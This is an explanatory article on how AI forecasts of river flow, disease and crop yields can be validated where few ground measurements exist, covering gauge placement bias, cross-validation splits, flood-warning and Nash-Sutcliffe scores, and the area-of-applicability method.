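# Validating AI predictions where there is little ground-truth data

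## What it means to test a prediction where nothing was measured

Validating a predictive model means comparing its outputs with measurements of what it predicts. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now forecast floods, disease and harvests in many places where nobody takes those measurements or the records are sparse, and people already rely on some of the forecasts. In these places the comparison is impossible or nearly impossible, so the case for trusting a forecast has to rest on evidence from elsewhere.

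Suppose a model uses recent rainfall, a weather forecast and maps of terrain and soil to predict a river's flow past a village, in cubic metres per second, for each of the next seven days. The village has no stream gauge to measure the actual flow. Hydrologists call the land that drains to a point without a gauge an ungauged basin.

In a health district with few clinics, a model predicts next month's malaria cases from temperature, rainfall and past reports. Those reports include only the patients who reached a clinic, got a diagnosis and had their case passed on by a clerk. Nobody has counted everyone who fell ill, so a model can match the reports closely and still miss most of the cases.

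A third model estimates the maize yield of a farming region, in tonnes per hectare, from satellite images. To check the estimate, somebody has to go to fields of known size and weigh the grain from them. Such measurements may exist for a few dozen fields, or for none.

These places lack ground truth, which is a measurement of what the model predicts, made independently of the model. A label is one ground-truth value for one place and time. Developers need labels to train the model, and they need other labels, which the model did not see in training, to test it. If an error runs through the whole record, as under-reporting does, the model learns the error in training and then scores well for repeating it, because the test labels contain the same error.

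### Where the gauges are

*Assessing placement bias of the global river gauge network* (Krabbenhoft, Allen and colleagues, 2022) mapped 32,091 stream gauges onto nearly 3 million river segments, each draining more than 25 square kilometres. That is about one gauge per hundred segments. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) similarly reports that only a few per cent of the world's watersheds have a gauge.

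Agencies put gauges where they have money and a use for the data, so the rivers with records differ from the rivers without. A model's average error on gauged rivers may therefore not be a fair estimate of its average error everywhere. It would be if the gauges were placed at random, because thirty thousand rivers are a large enough sample even though they are only one per cent of the total.

Nearing and colleagues found that the total length of a country's publicly available flow records correlates strongly with its gross domestic product. But almost 90% of the 1.8 billion people vulnerable to floods live in low- and middle-income countries, according to figures the same paper cites. The World Meteorological Organization's yearly survey, *State of Global Water Resources 2025* (2026), says that more than 80% of the reported deaths from water-related extremes over the past five years occurred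 in Asia and Africa, and that data gaps remain in hard-hit areas.

Where gauges are placed also depends on how people use rivers. Krabbenhoft and colleagues compared the distributions of 13 attributes among gauged rivers with those among all rivers. Gauges were overrepresented on large rivers that flow all year, on rivers with many dams, and in densely populated basins. There were too few on small streams, on rivers that dry up for part of the year, in protected areas, and in very hot or very cold regions. Poverty alone doesn't explain the pattern, since dry western North America and much of Australia were among the regions where a new gauge would do most to make the network representative. The steep Himalayas ranked low because mountain rivers as a class already have good coverage.

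Some of the rivers that lack gauges are also hard to predict. Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, evaluated Google's current flood model and found it least accurate in dry basins. Flow there rises and falls abruptly, and predicting it depends mostly on getting the rainfall right, whereas soil water, vegetation and snow smooth the response of wetter basins. Nearing, Gauch and Rothenberg (2026), in *The Effect of Geographical Bias in Streamflow Gauge Distribution*, found that a basin's dryness affects accuracy more than whether the basin has a gauge. An average score over gauged rivers therefore probably overstates a model's accuracy in dry regions. It may understate accuracy on small streams, because Nearing and colleagues found that the earlier Google model generally did better in smaller basins. Without the missing gauges, it is hard to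 establish how these two errors balance worldwide.

WMO's yearly water surveys now draw on many more river stations than they did at first. The first survey used 14 stations in 7 countries, according to ICWRGC's *WMO publishes its "State of Global Water Resources 2024 Report"*, a notice from a German-based water research centre. GRDC's *WMO State of Global Water Resources 2024*, from the Global Runoff Data Centre, the international archive of river-flow records, gives 713 stations in 26 countries for the 2023 edition and 2,777 in 41 countries a year later. The archive credits this growth to governments sharing more of their data, which doesn't mean that more gauges were built. The shared records still help people training global models, who couldn't use them before. But ICWRGC also warns that the total number of measurements worldwide is falling. Rich countries lose gauges too. Pomeroy (2011),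 in *IAHS Decade for Predictions in Ungauged Basins, PUB*, reports that Canada lost 725 of its roughly 3,500 stations during the 1990s.

### The decade on ungauged basins

Hydrologists knew all this long before they had AI models. Their standard tool was a physical model, a set of equations for how rain soaks in, evaporates and runs off. Some of the model's parameters can't be read off a map, so hydrologists fit them by adjusting the values until the simulated flow agrees with a long gauge record from the same river. They can't do this for an ungauged basin because it has no such record.

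The International Association of Hydrological Sciences (IAHS) worked on this problem from 2003 to 2012. The association's own account, *Prediction in Ungauged Basins (PUB)*, describes a grass-roots movement to reduce the uncertainty of hydrological predictions. The movement encouraged researchers to move away from statistics and fitted models, towards methods based on a better understanding of physical processes. The field's estimates had been poor. The 2007 paper *Prediction in ungauged basins* repeats the hydrologist John Rodda's remark that the field had been "guessing rather than assessing" the world's water resources, and points to estimates of South America's water budget that disagreed considerably.

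Accounts of the decade's results differ somewhat. IAHS considers it a success in both science and social impact, and cites the closing review by Hrachowitz and colleagues (2013) as concluding that the initiative was highly productive, based on the volume of publications and citations. Nearing and colleagues quote the same review as saying that much of the success had been "in gauged rather than in ungauged basins", with negative effects for developing countries in particular. These accounts can both be true, because a field can publish and learn a great deal without getting better at predicting flow on rivers it has never measured. The task itself may be part of the problem, since hydrologists can directly demonstrate success only on a river that has a gauge.

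Machine learning has since made it possible to predict flow in basins that have no gauge. A neural network trained on thousands of gauged basins at once learns general relations between weather, landscape and flow, and can then predict flow in any basin that has weather data and a map. Cohen and colleagues released simulated flows for more than a million locations. But without a gauge, the predictions still can't be checked against measured flow, and Nearing and colleagues write that there is often no way to evaluate reliability in a location without ground truth.

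Better coverage would also improve the predictions, though perhaps less than expected. Nearing, Gauch and Rothenberg estimate that gauges in every watershed on Earth would raise the accuracy of the best global models by about 20% on a standard score, with the largest gain in Africa. They projected this from cross-validation experiments, because nobody can install gauges in every watershed to test it directly.

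### The vocabulary of a test

Both Google river models are long short-term memory (LSTM) networks. An LSTM is a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a set of stored numbers forward. At each step, learned "gates" control how much of the store to keep, replace or pass on. When an LSTM processes a year of daily weather data, it can keep track of slow influences on a river, such as snow that fell in January and melts in April.

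The weather data for training usually come, at least in part, from a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. In live use, the river model has to run on weather forecasts, which contain errors that a reconstruction made with hindsight does not. A difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use is called a distribution shift. Cohen and colleagues have flow records from 1980 onward, but the archives of the two forecast products they use begin only around 2012 and 2016. They filled the earlier years with reanalysis data, assuming that its statistics resemble those of the forecasts. *AIFL* (2026), another global river model, was trained first on reanalysis and then fine-tuned on archived output of a working forecast system. Distribution shifts also occur between places and over time. A model trained on European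 rivers may be used in the Sahel, where the soils differ, and a new dam can make thirty years of records from the same river misleading.

Lead time is the interval between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes. A forecast issued on Monday for Thursday has a lead time of three days, and a nowcast has a lead time of zero. Accuracy normally falls as lead time grows, so a score is hard to interpret without its lead time.

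Hydrologists classify floods by return period, the average interval between events of at least a given size. A 10-year flood has a 10% chance of happening in any one year, so the chance that a decade contains none is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Even well-measured rivers therefore have few recorded large floods to test predictions against. In one comparison, Nearing and colleagues could score predictions at 3,673 gauges for 2-year floods but only 2,920 for 10-year floods.

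Cross-validation makes the most of the available labels. The tester divides the data into, for example, ten parts, trains the model on nine, scores it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing. The choice of parts determines what the score measures. If the data are divided by year, the model is tested on rivers it was also trained on, using data from other years. Dividing by river instead keeps all data from the test rivers out of training, so each test river stands in for an ungauged basin.

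### Scoring warnings and flows

Suppose a gauge recorded 10 floods in 20 years. Over the same period a model issued 12 warnings, and 6 of them matched a flood. (What counts as a match is itself a choice. Nearing and colleagues allowed the predicted and observed flows to cross their flood thresholds up to two days apart.) Precision is the share of warnings that a flood followed, and recall is the share of floods that a warning preceded:

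precision = matches ÷ warnings = 6 ÷ 12 = 0.50

recall = matches ÷ floods = 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60

The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.60 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.55

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't score well by issuing a warning every day. Such a model would have a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.001. The ordinary average of those is about 0.5, but F1 is under 0.003. None of these scores counts correctly predicted quiet days, because a model that never issued a warning would be right on more than 99.8% of days over 20 years.

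To score the whole run of daily flows, hydrologists most often use the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE). With *o* for the observed flow on each day, *p* for the predicted flow and *ō* for the average of the observed flows,

NSE = 1 − Σ(*o* − *p*)² ÷ Σ(*o* − *ō*)²

where Σ means a sum over all days. A perfect prediction scores 1. Predicting the observed average every day scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative. Take four days with observed flows of 10, 20, 60 and 30, which average 30, and predictions of 15, 20, 45 and 30. The squared errors add up to 250 and the squared departures from the average to 1,400, so the NSE is 1 − 250/1,400, or about 0.82. Of that 250, the one high-flow day contributes 225. Squaring makes the score depend heavily on the peaks.

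Without a gauge, only the 12 warnings remain of the three counts in the flood example, because nobody knows how many floods there were or how many of the warnings were right. Scores based on those counts cannot be computed, and neither can the NSE, because every term in it contains an observed flow. Any value quoted for these scores on an ungauged river is an estimate carried over from other rivers.

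### Four questions inside one word

The word "validated" can refer to any of four separate findings about a model, and each is weak evidence for the others.

The simplest evidence is the model's accuracy where it was tested. Cohen and colleagues report a median NSE of 0.83 for same-day flow and 0.64 at a lead time of seven days. These results cover about 1,200 basins whose gauges had contributed training data, in years withheld from training. They are solid for those basins, though half of the basins scored below the median.

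The accuracy may not carry over to untested places. When Cohen and colleagues withheld the test basins from training entirely, the same-day NSE fell by a median of 0.12. This is the right kind of experiment and the result is fairly reassuring, but every river in it had a gauge. If the test set has the placement bias that Krabbenhoft and colleagues measured, the million other locations probably include far more small, dry and intermittent rivers than it does. The 0.12 is a fair guide for ungauged rivers that resemble gauged ones. The same reasoning applies to a disease model tested only in districts with good clinics.

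Many models also output a range or a probability with their best estimate, and this stated uncertainty can be wrong even when the best estimate is good. If a model gives a 90% interval for each of 100 days, the true flow should fall inside about 90 of them. If it falls inside only 60, the model is overconfident, and its NSE may not reveal this. Both Google models produce a full probability distribution for each day's flow, but their accuracy scores use a single value computed from it, the median for Nearing and colleagues and the mean for Cohen and colleagues, so the scores don't test the stated uncertainty. That uncertainty matters most in unfamiliar places, where the intervals should widen, but checking whether they do requires the same missing ground truth.

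The last question, and the one a relief agency or ministry faces, is whether the model is good enough for a particular decision. A score alone is not enough to decide this. Half of the warnings in the worked example were false alarms, which may be acceptable for a text message telling people to watch the river but unacceptable for emptying a hospital. A second model with a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.50 would have exactly the same F1, yet it would be a better choice for the hospital decision and a worse one for the text messages. Lead time also matters, since a flawless nowcast is of little use to a town that needs two days to evacuate. So does the existing alternative, since even a mediocre warning may save lives where people currently get none.

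A model can be inaccurate and still be good enough for the decision. If it predicts half the true value for every flow, that error will greatly lower its NSE. But an agency that sets its alarm level from the model's own past output, instead of from a gauge, could still issue warnings on the right days.

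## Testing river models on places withheld from training

Hydrologists were testing models on withheld rivers before anyone trained a neural network to predict floods. In *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models* (1986), Vít Klemeš argued that a test should resemble the task the model will be used for, and he set out a series of tests from easy to hard.

The split-sample test suits a river that has a flow record and a fairly stable climate. A hydrologist cuts the record in two, fits the model to the first half and scores it on the second, then swaps the halves and does it again. The model passes if both scores are acceptable.

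Klemeš proposed the proxy-basin test for rivers without a flow record. Suppose an engineer needs flows for an ungauged basin, C. She finds two gauged basins in the same region, A and B. She fits the model to A and scores it on B, then fits it to B and scores it on A. If the model does well both times, she has some reason to trust it on C.

To find out whether a model will also work in a drier future, a hydrologist can fit it to the wettest years on record and score it on the driest. Klemeš called this a differential split-sample test. In his hardest test, a model fitted to wet years in basin A is scored on dry years in basin B.

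A withheld-place test of an AI model is a proxy-basin test with hundreds or thousands of basins. Using more basins helps, since a good result on two may be luck. But while Klemeš's engineer picks A and B because they resemble C, the developers of a global model often pick test basins at random from those that have gauges, which can make the test too easy.

### Two gauges on one river

Suppose one gauge stands where a river drains 1,000 square kilometres, and another a few kilometres downstream, where it drains 1,040. Nearly all the water that passes the second gauge has already passed the first. Nearing and colleagues train their model to predict flow per unit of basin area, and the two records would be almost the same on that scale.

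Now a tester divides all the gauges at random into ten parts. The two gauges land in different parts about nine times out of ten, so a model tested on one has usually been trained on the other. The test site then counts as ungauged even though the training data contain a near-copy of its record.

The model receives a list of attributes for each basin, such as elevation, soil, forest cover and reservoir area, but not the river's name. Google's current version uses 92 attributes. Our two basins share 96% of their land, so their lists are nearly identical, and the network can use them to identify the location. From the first gauge, it can learn that a basin with these attributes responds slowly to rain, perhaps because of porous rock that no map shows. It will then get the second gauge right by applying what it learned from the first. If the training data also cover the test years, the network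 can even learn the individual floods.

Oliver Konold and Karsten Schulz, hydrologists at BOKU University in Vienna, raised this problem in the public discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper. They cite Roberts and colleagues (2017), who showed that random splits that leave neighbouring places in the training data tend to give more optimistic scores than splits that withhold whole blocks of territory.

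A random split is still a fair test for some users. If a village lies a short way downstream from a gauge, the deployed model will have trained on that gauge's data, so the test matches real use. A random split is too easy a test for a village whose nearest gauge is 500 kilometres away.

### Four ways to divide 5,680 gauges

Nearing and colleagues tested Google's first global river model, since replaced, on withheld places in four ways. They started with 5,680 gauges from the Global Runoff Data Centre, on basins ranging from 2 square kilometres to 4.7 million. They had already excluded gauges whose reported drainage area differed by more than 20% from the area on their maps, because the model would have received weather for the wrong piece of land.

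They first separated the data by time. The model uses the previous 365 days of weather for each prediction, so a training example from January 2011 would contain nearly all the weather of 2010. To keep the training and test data from overlapping, they removed from training everything within a year of the test data, at every gauge.

Then they split the data by place into ten random parts and repeated the training until every gauge, in every year from 1984 to 2021, had a prediction from a model trained on neither that gauge nor that year. This prevents only part of the leakage between neighbouring gauges. A model predicting the 2010 flood at a downstream gauge has not trained on the upstream gauge's record of that flood, but it can still learn from the upstream record in other years how the river usually responds to rain.

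Three harder designs still separated training and test data by time but changed how they separated them by place. In one, the team sorted the gauges into eight groups and kept each terminal watershed, the land that drains to the same river mouth, in one group. This prevents gauges on the same river from appearing in both the training and test data. However, the river in the next valley may still be in the training data, and it gets many of the same storms.

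In another design, they withheld one of 13 climate zones at a time, so a model tested on deserts, for example, had no deserts in its training data. This comes closest to Klemeš's hardest test, because both the place and the conditions are new. In the remaining design, they withheld each of six continents in turn.

It isn't obvious which of these tests is hardest. Withholding Africa removes every African neighbour, but a savanna river may have close counterparts in Australia or South America that are still in the training data. Withholding a climate zone removes those counterparts but can leave in gauges just across the zone's border. The tests also differ in how much training data they leave. A model trained without a densely gauged continent may score worse simply because it had much less data, and the score alone can't separate that effect from the effect of distance.

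All the scores in the main text come from the ten random parts, where a test gauge is most likely to have a neighbour in training. Nearing and colleagues report the results of the harder splits in the paper's extended data. The paper's best-known finding is that the AI model's flood warnings in withheld basins, up to five days ahead, were about as reliable as same-day estimates from the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), the European Union's physical forecasting system. Because this finding comes from the random split, it strictly applies only to ungauged basins with gauged neighbours about as close as those of the test gauges.

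Leakage can't explain the whole result, however. GloFAS's developers had fitted their model to some of the same gauges, and refitting it for each split would have taken too much computing time. The AI model got better NSE scores at withheld gauges than GloFAS did at the gauges it was fitted to, and roughly equal results on the score the developers had used for the fitting. Leakage from a neighbour's record is at best as useful as the river's own record, which GloFAS had at the gauges it was fitted to.

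Cross-validation also slightly underestimates how well the final model performs, because it scores temporary models that are each trained on only part of the data, whereas the final model can train on all of it.

### What version 2 gained, and where

Between the first and second versions, Google increased the number of training gauges from 5,680 to 15,923, replaced the network's architecture, and added rainfall and temperature data from GraphCast, an AI weather model built by Google DeepMind.

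Cohen and colleagues tested it on each year from 2016 to 2023, using a model trained without data from that year, the year before or the year after. They used the 1,222 basins that version 1, version 2 and a third system, GEOGLOWS, all cover. For the withheld-place test, they left out a single set of basins, whereas the version 1 test had divided the basins into ten random parts and left out each in turn.

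The amount of computing required may be the reason for the single set. *RiverFormer* (Ozer, Papp and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a rival model, calculates that eight test years and an ensemble of three networks require 24 training runs. Ten spatial parts would raise that to 240. The paper also points out that testing year by year has a weakness, because a model that has to predict 2016 may have trained on data from 2020 and so may already reflect a dam or a change in land use that came later. A live forecast never has that advantage. Ozer and colleagues instead trained on data up to October 2019, used the following year to choose among versions of the model, and tested only on what came afterwards.

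The results for version 2, with and without GraphCast, are below. "Local data" means the training data included the test basin's own record from other years.

| | Without GraphCast | With GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| Same day: median NSE with local data | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Same day: median loss when local data are withheld | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Seven days ahead: median NSE with local data | 0.50 | 0.64 |
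| Seven days ahead: median loss when local data are withheld | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Seven days ahead: median NSE without local data | 0.37 | 0.48 |

The median losses are smaller than the gaps between the medians. Seven days ahead, with GraphCast, the median falls from 0.64 to 0.48, a gap of 0.16, but the median loss in the table is 0.10. The two figures differ because Cohen and colleagues calculated the loss for each basin and then took the median of those losses. Half of the basins lose more than the median loss, so a planner who subtracts 0.12 from the gauged score is allowing only for a typical basin.

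GraphCast improves the forecasts, but it helps most where the model has local data. For same-day forecasts, it raises the gauged median by 0.05 but also increases the loss from withholding basins by 0.05, so withheld basins probably gain very little. Seven days ahead, withheld basins gain a good deal, from 0.37 to 0.48. GraphCast may help more in gauged basins because a local flow record lets the network learn and correct for its usual rainfall errors there. Without that record, the network has to use a correction learned elsewhere.

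Cohen and colleagues found that the new architecture and the extra gauges, without GraphCast, improved NSE at every lead time in basins where the model had local data, but brought no measurable improvement in withheld basins. Seven days ahead, the median NSE in withheld basins was 0.37 for both version 1 and version 2 without GraphCast.

This is a disappointing result from nearly three times as many gauges. The added records may come largely from kinds of rivers that the first version already covered well. Alternatively, the comparison may be misleading, because the two versions were evaluated with different spatial tests. If the test basins in version 2's single set had fewer gauged neighbours than those in version 1's random parts, version 2 had the harder test, which could have hidden a real improvement. Wenzhong Li, one of the two reviewers, asked how the team chose the withheld basins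 and why one split was enough. Konold and Schulz asked for an experiment that separates the effect of the extra data from that of the architecture.

The paper's headline gains in lead time also depend on local data. For each lead time, Cohen and colleagues compared version 2's NSE in every basin with version 1's same-day NSE, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether version 2 was significantly worse. With local data, version 2 was not significantly worse up to six days ahead, but in withheld basins this held only one day ahead. The one-day figure is therefore the relevant one for planning warnings on ungauged rivers.

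### Did some basins change status?

The other reviewer of Cohen and colleagues, Dai Yamazaki, raised a more basic concern. Version 2 trained on many new gauges, so a basin could have been ungauged for version 1 and gauged for version 2. Its score would then rise because the model had trained on the basin's own record, but a reader might credit the new architecture or GraphCast. Yamazaki asked for separate results for basins that were gauged in both versions, ungauged in both, or ungauged only in version 1. The comments posted up to mid-June 2026 include no reply from the Google team.

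The study's design partly resolves this. Every shared test basin comes from version 1's runs, and Cohen and colleagues score each version both with and without local data. An outright change of status therefore looks unlikely among the 1,222 basins, although a table would be stronger evidence than this inference.

It is harder to rule out that some basins withheld from both versions gained a gauged neighbour in version 2, which added 10,000 gauges. This would have helped version 2 in the withheld-place test, which makes the lack of improvement there more surprising. It would be useful to report the distance from each withheld basin to the nearest training gauge in both versions, alongside Yamazaki's three groups.

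### Random halves and whole quarters

A European model shows how much the choice of split can matter. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (Shams Eddin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that predicts flow in every cell of a fine grid, up to ten days ahead. Its main novelty is a routing step that passes the network's results for upstream cells to the cells downstream. Google's models instead treat each basin as a single unit, with weather averaged across it.

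In one test, the team randomly split 480 gauges into two groups of 240. They trained a model on each group to forecast up to four days ahead, then scored it on the other group for the years 2010 to 2025. Across the 480 gauges, the median R², which can be read like the NSE here, was 0.545, and the mean was only 0.202.

Such a gap between median and mean implies some very bad scores. For example, nine gauges at 0.55 and one at −2.95 have a median of 0.55 and a mean of 0.20. The team repeated the test on 892 gauges from another collection and found a similar pattern, with a median of 0.581 and a mean of 0.316. Predictions were fairly good for a typical withheld river, but for some rivers they were far worse than a constant prediction of the average flow. Some researchers try to tell from a basin's attributes whether predictions for its river will be good or bad.

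The test is stricter than Google's random split in one way, because each model trains on only half of the gauges and a test gauge's nearest neighbour is in the training half only about half of the time. It may be easier in two other ways. The team's main training period runs from 1992 to 2021, so the test years probably overlap with it, and the network could then have trained on the same floods at a neighbouring gauge. The team also normally starts by training the network on a physical model's reconstruction of past flow in every grid cell. If they did this here, the network had already trained on an approximate record for each test gauge.

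Shams Eddin and colleagues then tried a much harder split. They cut central Europe into quarters at 51° north and 10.5° east, trained a model on three of them up to 2021, and scored it on the fourth from 2022 to 2025, repeating this for each quarter. For comparison, they scored a model trained on the whole region over the same cells and years. They grouped the 280,820 cells into six classes by the size of the area upstream. These are the median R² values for three of the classes:

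| Area upstream (km²) | Trained on the whole region | Quarter withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 85 to 559 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Over 559 | 0.62 | −0.14 |

These losses, from 0.33 to 0.76, are several times larger than Google's 0.12. They aren't directly comparable, because these scores measure how well the network imitates the physical model's reconstruction in a new region. They also come from one network on one continent, trained on far fewer kinds of rivers than a global model. But the target was the same in both columns, so the drop comes from withholding the region. It occurred even though the withheld quarter of central Europe has much the same climate as its neighbours.

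The routing step also helps more on the harder split. For basins of 85 to 559 square kilometres, it raised R² from 0.56 to 0.59 when the model had trained on the whole region, a difference a developer might well ignore. With the quarter withheld, it raised R² from −0.60 to 0.14. Developers who compare designs using only the easy test may discard the one that works better in new places.

Some recent work has made block splits the standard. *EvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for environmental models, withholds whole clusters of basins for its ungauged test, and its plan for other subjects, such as air quality, is to withhold whole regions of monitoring sites.

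### Where the data really are sparse

Most gauges that a tester can withhold are in well-measured regions. Ozer and colleagues were able to compare five models, including Google's version 1, at 1,033 gauges. Of these, 738 were in North America, 102 in Africa, 8 in South America and none in Asia. The researchers note that the overall results mainly reflect North America.

Scores differ widely by region. Over the year from October 2020, version 1 had a median NSE of 0.71 at the European gauges and 0.26 at the African ones. Ozer and colleagues' model scored higher on both continents, at 0.74 and 0.36, but the gap was almost as wide. These scores are for later years at gauges that had contributed training data, so the African scores are low even when no gauges are withheld from training.

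When a test withholds a river gauge in Ohio, the state's rain gauges still feed into the weather data that the model receives, the maps of soil and land use are still good, and dozens of similar rivers nearby still have long records. A basin that really lacks data is likely to lack several of these things at once, so the usual withheld-place test measures the effect of losing the river record and little else.

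*Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin* (Tlhomole, Borgomeo and colleagues, 2026) studies a basin of this kind, which drains about 408,000 square kilometres of South Africa, Botswana, Zimbabwe and Mozambique. The team had daily records from 68 stations, all in South Africa, and kept the 53 with good enough data. They trained an LSTM on data from 2001 to 2010, used the next three years to check it during development, and tested it on data from October 2013 to October 2024.

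They tried three sets of inputs:

| Inputs | Median NSE | Mean NSE | Stations below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall only | −0.378 | −4.688 | 41 of 53 |
| Rainfall and other weather data | −0.694 | −4.115 | 36 of 53 |
| Weather data and basin attributes | 0.109 | −0.116 | 16 of 53 |

Even with the best inputs, the model predicted flow at 16 stations less accurately than each station's average would have, and its highest score at any station was about 0.48. The large improvement from adding basin attributes makes sense, because without them a single network cannot distinguish a steep, wet basin from a flat, dry one.

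This was a split-sample test in Klemeš's terms, since the model was trained and tested on the same stations, which should have made it easier than a test on withheld places. But the model trained on only 53 stations and about ten years of data, with no rivers from elsewhere. It also used only 30 days of weather before each prediction, while Google's models used 365. A month is too short to show how much water the ground has stored over a rainy season. Some of the shortfall is therefore probably due to the model, and the score of 0.109 is weak evidence of how a global model would do in the Limpopo.

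Tlhomole and colleagues attribute the poor results to conditions that would also affect a global model. Many stations record no flow for long periods. Much of the rain falls in local storms, and there may be too few ground measurements to correct the rainfall products. People also control much of the basin's water through at least 345 dams, irrigation, and large transfers to and from other basins.

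Flow below a dam is especially hard to predict because it depends on the operator's decisions. At a station just below Hartbeespoort Dam, the network trained on all stations scored 0.006. Training it on that station alone, with the same weather inputs, raised the score to 0.313, and adding satellite data on how far the reservoir was below its full level raised it to 0.416. Hydrologists usually get better results by training on many basins at once, so the improvement from training on one station is unusual. It suggests that the station's own record contained information about the dam that was missing from the other stations' records.

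Similar evidence comes from *Hapi*, a hydrological forecasting model that its developers checked against gauges in the United States. *Hapi* (2026) reports a median NSE of 0.030 for forecasts one day ahead at the 220 gauges whose names mention a dam or reservoir, and 0.168 at the rest. Many gauges below dams don't mention them in their names, so the true difference may be larger. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that, in withheld basins, version 2 improved less on version 1 where lakes and reservoirs cover more of the land.

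Google's median loss of 0.12 is therefore probably too optimistic for a river like the Limpopo, and no published figure can directly replace it. Training a global model without any gauges from southern Africa and scoring it at the 53 Limpopo stations would be more informative. That test would still not cover Botswana, Zimbabwe or Mozambique, because all the stations are in South Africa.

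## Estimating where a test result still applies

A planner in Botswana has no local test results, but she can check whether her river resembles rivers on which a model did well. Distance is only a rough guide to similarity, since two basins 50 kilometres apart may lie on opposite sides of a mountain range, one wet and one dry.

Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into Unknown Space?*, proposed comparing places by a model's predictors (its input values). Their method maps an area of applicability, the places similar enough to the training data that the cross-validation error is, on average, a fair guide to the model's error there. They developed it for models that turn scattered field samples into maps of soil or vegetation. It needs only a list of predictors for each place, so a hydrologist can also apply it to river basins.

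### Calculating the area of applicability

Suppose a river model uses two attributes of each basin, yearly rainfall and elevation. The calculation for a new basin has five steps:

1. Scale the predictors. For each one, subtract the mean of the training basins and divide by their standard deviation, so that millimetres and metres become comparable. Say the new basin gets 400 mm less rain than a certain training basin and lies 1,200 metres higher. If the standard deviations are 250 mm and 400 metres, the scaled differences are 1.6 and 3.0.
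2. Weight the predictors by their importance to the model. One way to measure importance is to shuffle a predictor's values among the places and see how much the model's error grows. With weights of 1.5 for rainfall and 0.6 for elevation, the differences become 2.4 and 1.8.
3. Calculate the distance to every training basin and keep the shortest. If the basin in step 1 is the nearest, the distance is √(2.4² + 1.8²) = 3.0.
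4. Divide by the mean distance between all pairs of training basins. If that mean is 2.0, the result is 1.5. Meyer and Pebesma call it the dissimilarity index.
5. Compare the index with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, the new basin lies well outside the area of applicability.

An index of 0 means the new basin has the same predictor values as some training basin. If the index is above 1, the new basin is further from its nearest training basin than training basins typically are from each other.

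The threshold comes from cross-validation, which divides the data into parts called folds. Each training basin gets its own index, calculated from the nearest training basin in a different fold. These values show how unfamiliar the test basins were to the model during cross-validation. Meyer and Pebesma set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the values. Two papers that make maps from satellite data, *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) and *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), instead add 1.5 times the interquartile range to the third quartile. If the middle half of the training values runs from 0.20 to 0.36, the threshold under this rule is 0.36 + 1.5 × 0.16 = 0.60.

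To check whether the boundary falls in the right place, Meyer and Pebesma needed maps with a true value at every point, so they made some up. They calculated artificial variables from European climate data, sampled 25 to 100 random points, and trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Over 972 such runs, the true error inside the area of applicability differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average. In one run, where the variable ranged from 0 to 1, the cross-validation error was 0.08, and the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside. (These are root mean square errors: the square root of the average squared error.)

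Data from real rivers are unlikely to divide so cleanly. The artificial variables depended only on climate data that the model also received, so unfamiliar conditions were almost the only possible source of error. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker relationship where the predictors explain less. They also point out that a high index doesn't prove a prediction wrong. The model may happen to be right in a place unlike any it was trained on, but no test has covered such a place.

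The area also depends on the test that sets the threshold. When Meyer and Pebesma trained a model on 500 points in 50 tight clusters, testing with random folds gave an error of 0.021, while withholding whole clusters gave 0.039. Both estimates were close to the true errors inside their own areas, 0.024 and 0.043, but the area for the random folds was considerably smaller. A low error from an easy test can therefore be correct but apply to very few places outside the training clusters.

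### One neighbour or many

The index uses only the nearest training point, so a single odd basin, perhaps one with a faulty gauge, can bring a whole class of rivers inside the area. *Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggests also counting the training points with similar predictor values. *The CAST Package for Training and Assessment of Spatial Prediction Models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) describes free software that counts the training points within the threshold distance of each new place.

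*Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026) found that the tenth of soil samples with the largest errors accounted for 39.7% of the model's total error. These samples had an average of 8 other samples within a kilometre, against 87 for the rest, and their predictors were less like the training data. This doesn't show that isolation caused the errors, because some of the worst-predicted samples came from the Siberian Arctic, where the extreme climate may make prediction hard in any case.

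The software can also estimate the error at each new place instead of drawing a sharp boundary. It does this by fitting a curve that relates the error in cross-validation to the index. To cover a wide range of index values, the user can repeat the cross-validation with folds that group similar points together, from three large groups down to single points. A ministry could then set its own limit on the expected error. But the estimate accounts only for error that comes from unfamiliar predictor values.

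### Can a test be too hard?

*Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues, 2021) argues that putting more distance between test and training places does not always give a more accurate score, even though random splits leave neighbours of the test places in the training data.

In one study, researchers took an existing map of forest biomass, covering 928 by 1,642 kilometres of the Amazon basin, and treated it as the truth. They drew 500 points from it, trained a random forest to predict biomass from 28 variables such as climate and soil, and estimated the model's error by several kinds of cross-validation. Then they compared each estimate with the true error over the whole map. They repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns.

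Random folds gave nearly the right error when the points covered the area well, either on a regular grid or at random. When the points were in clusters, the estimated error was too low. Wadoux and colleagues also tried two spatial methods, one that withheld whole patches of territory and one that excluded every training point within about 350 kilometres of the test point. Both overestimated the error for all three patterns, and the exclusion method's estimates were far too high. If the training points cover the whole area, hardly anywhere on the map is 350 kilometres from one, so the exclusion method tests predictions at distances that the map's users will rarely encounter.

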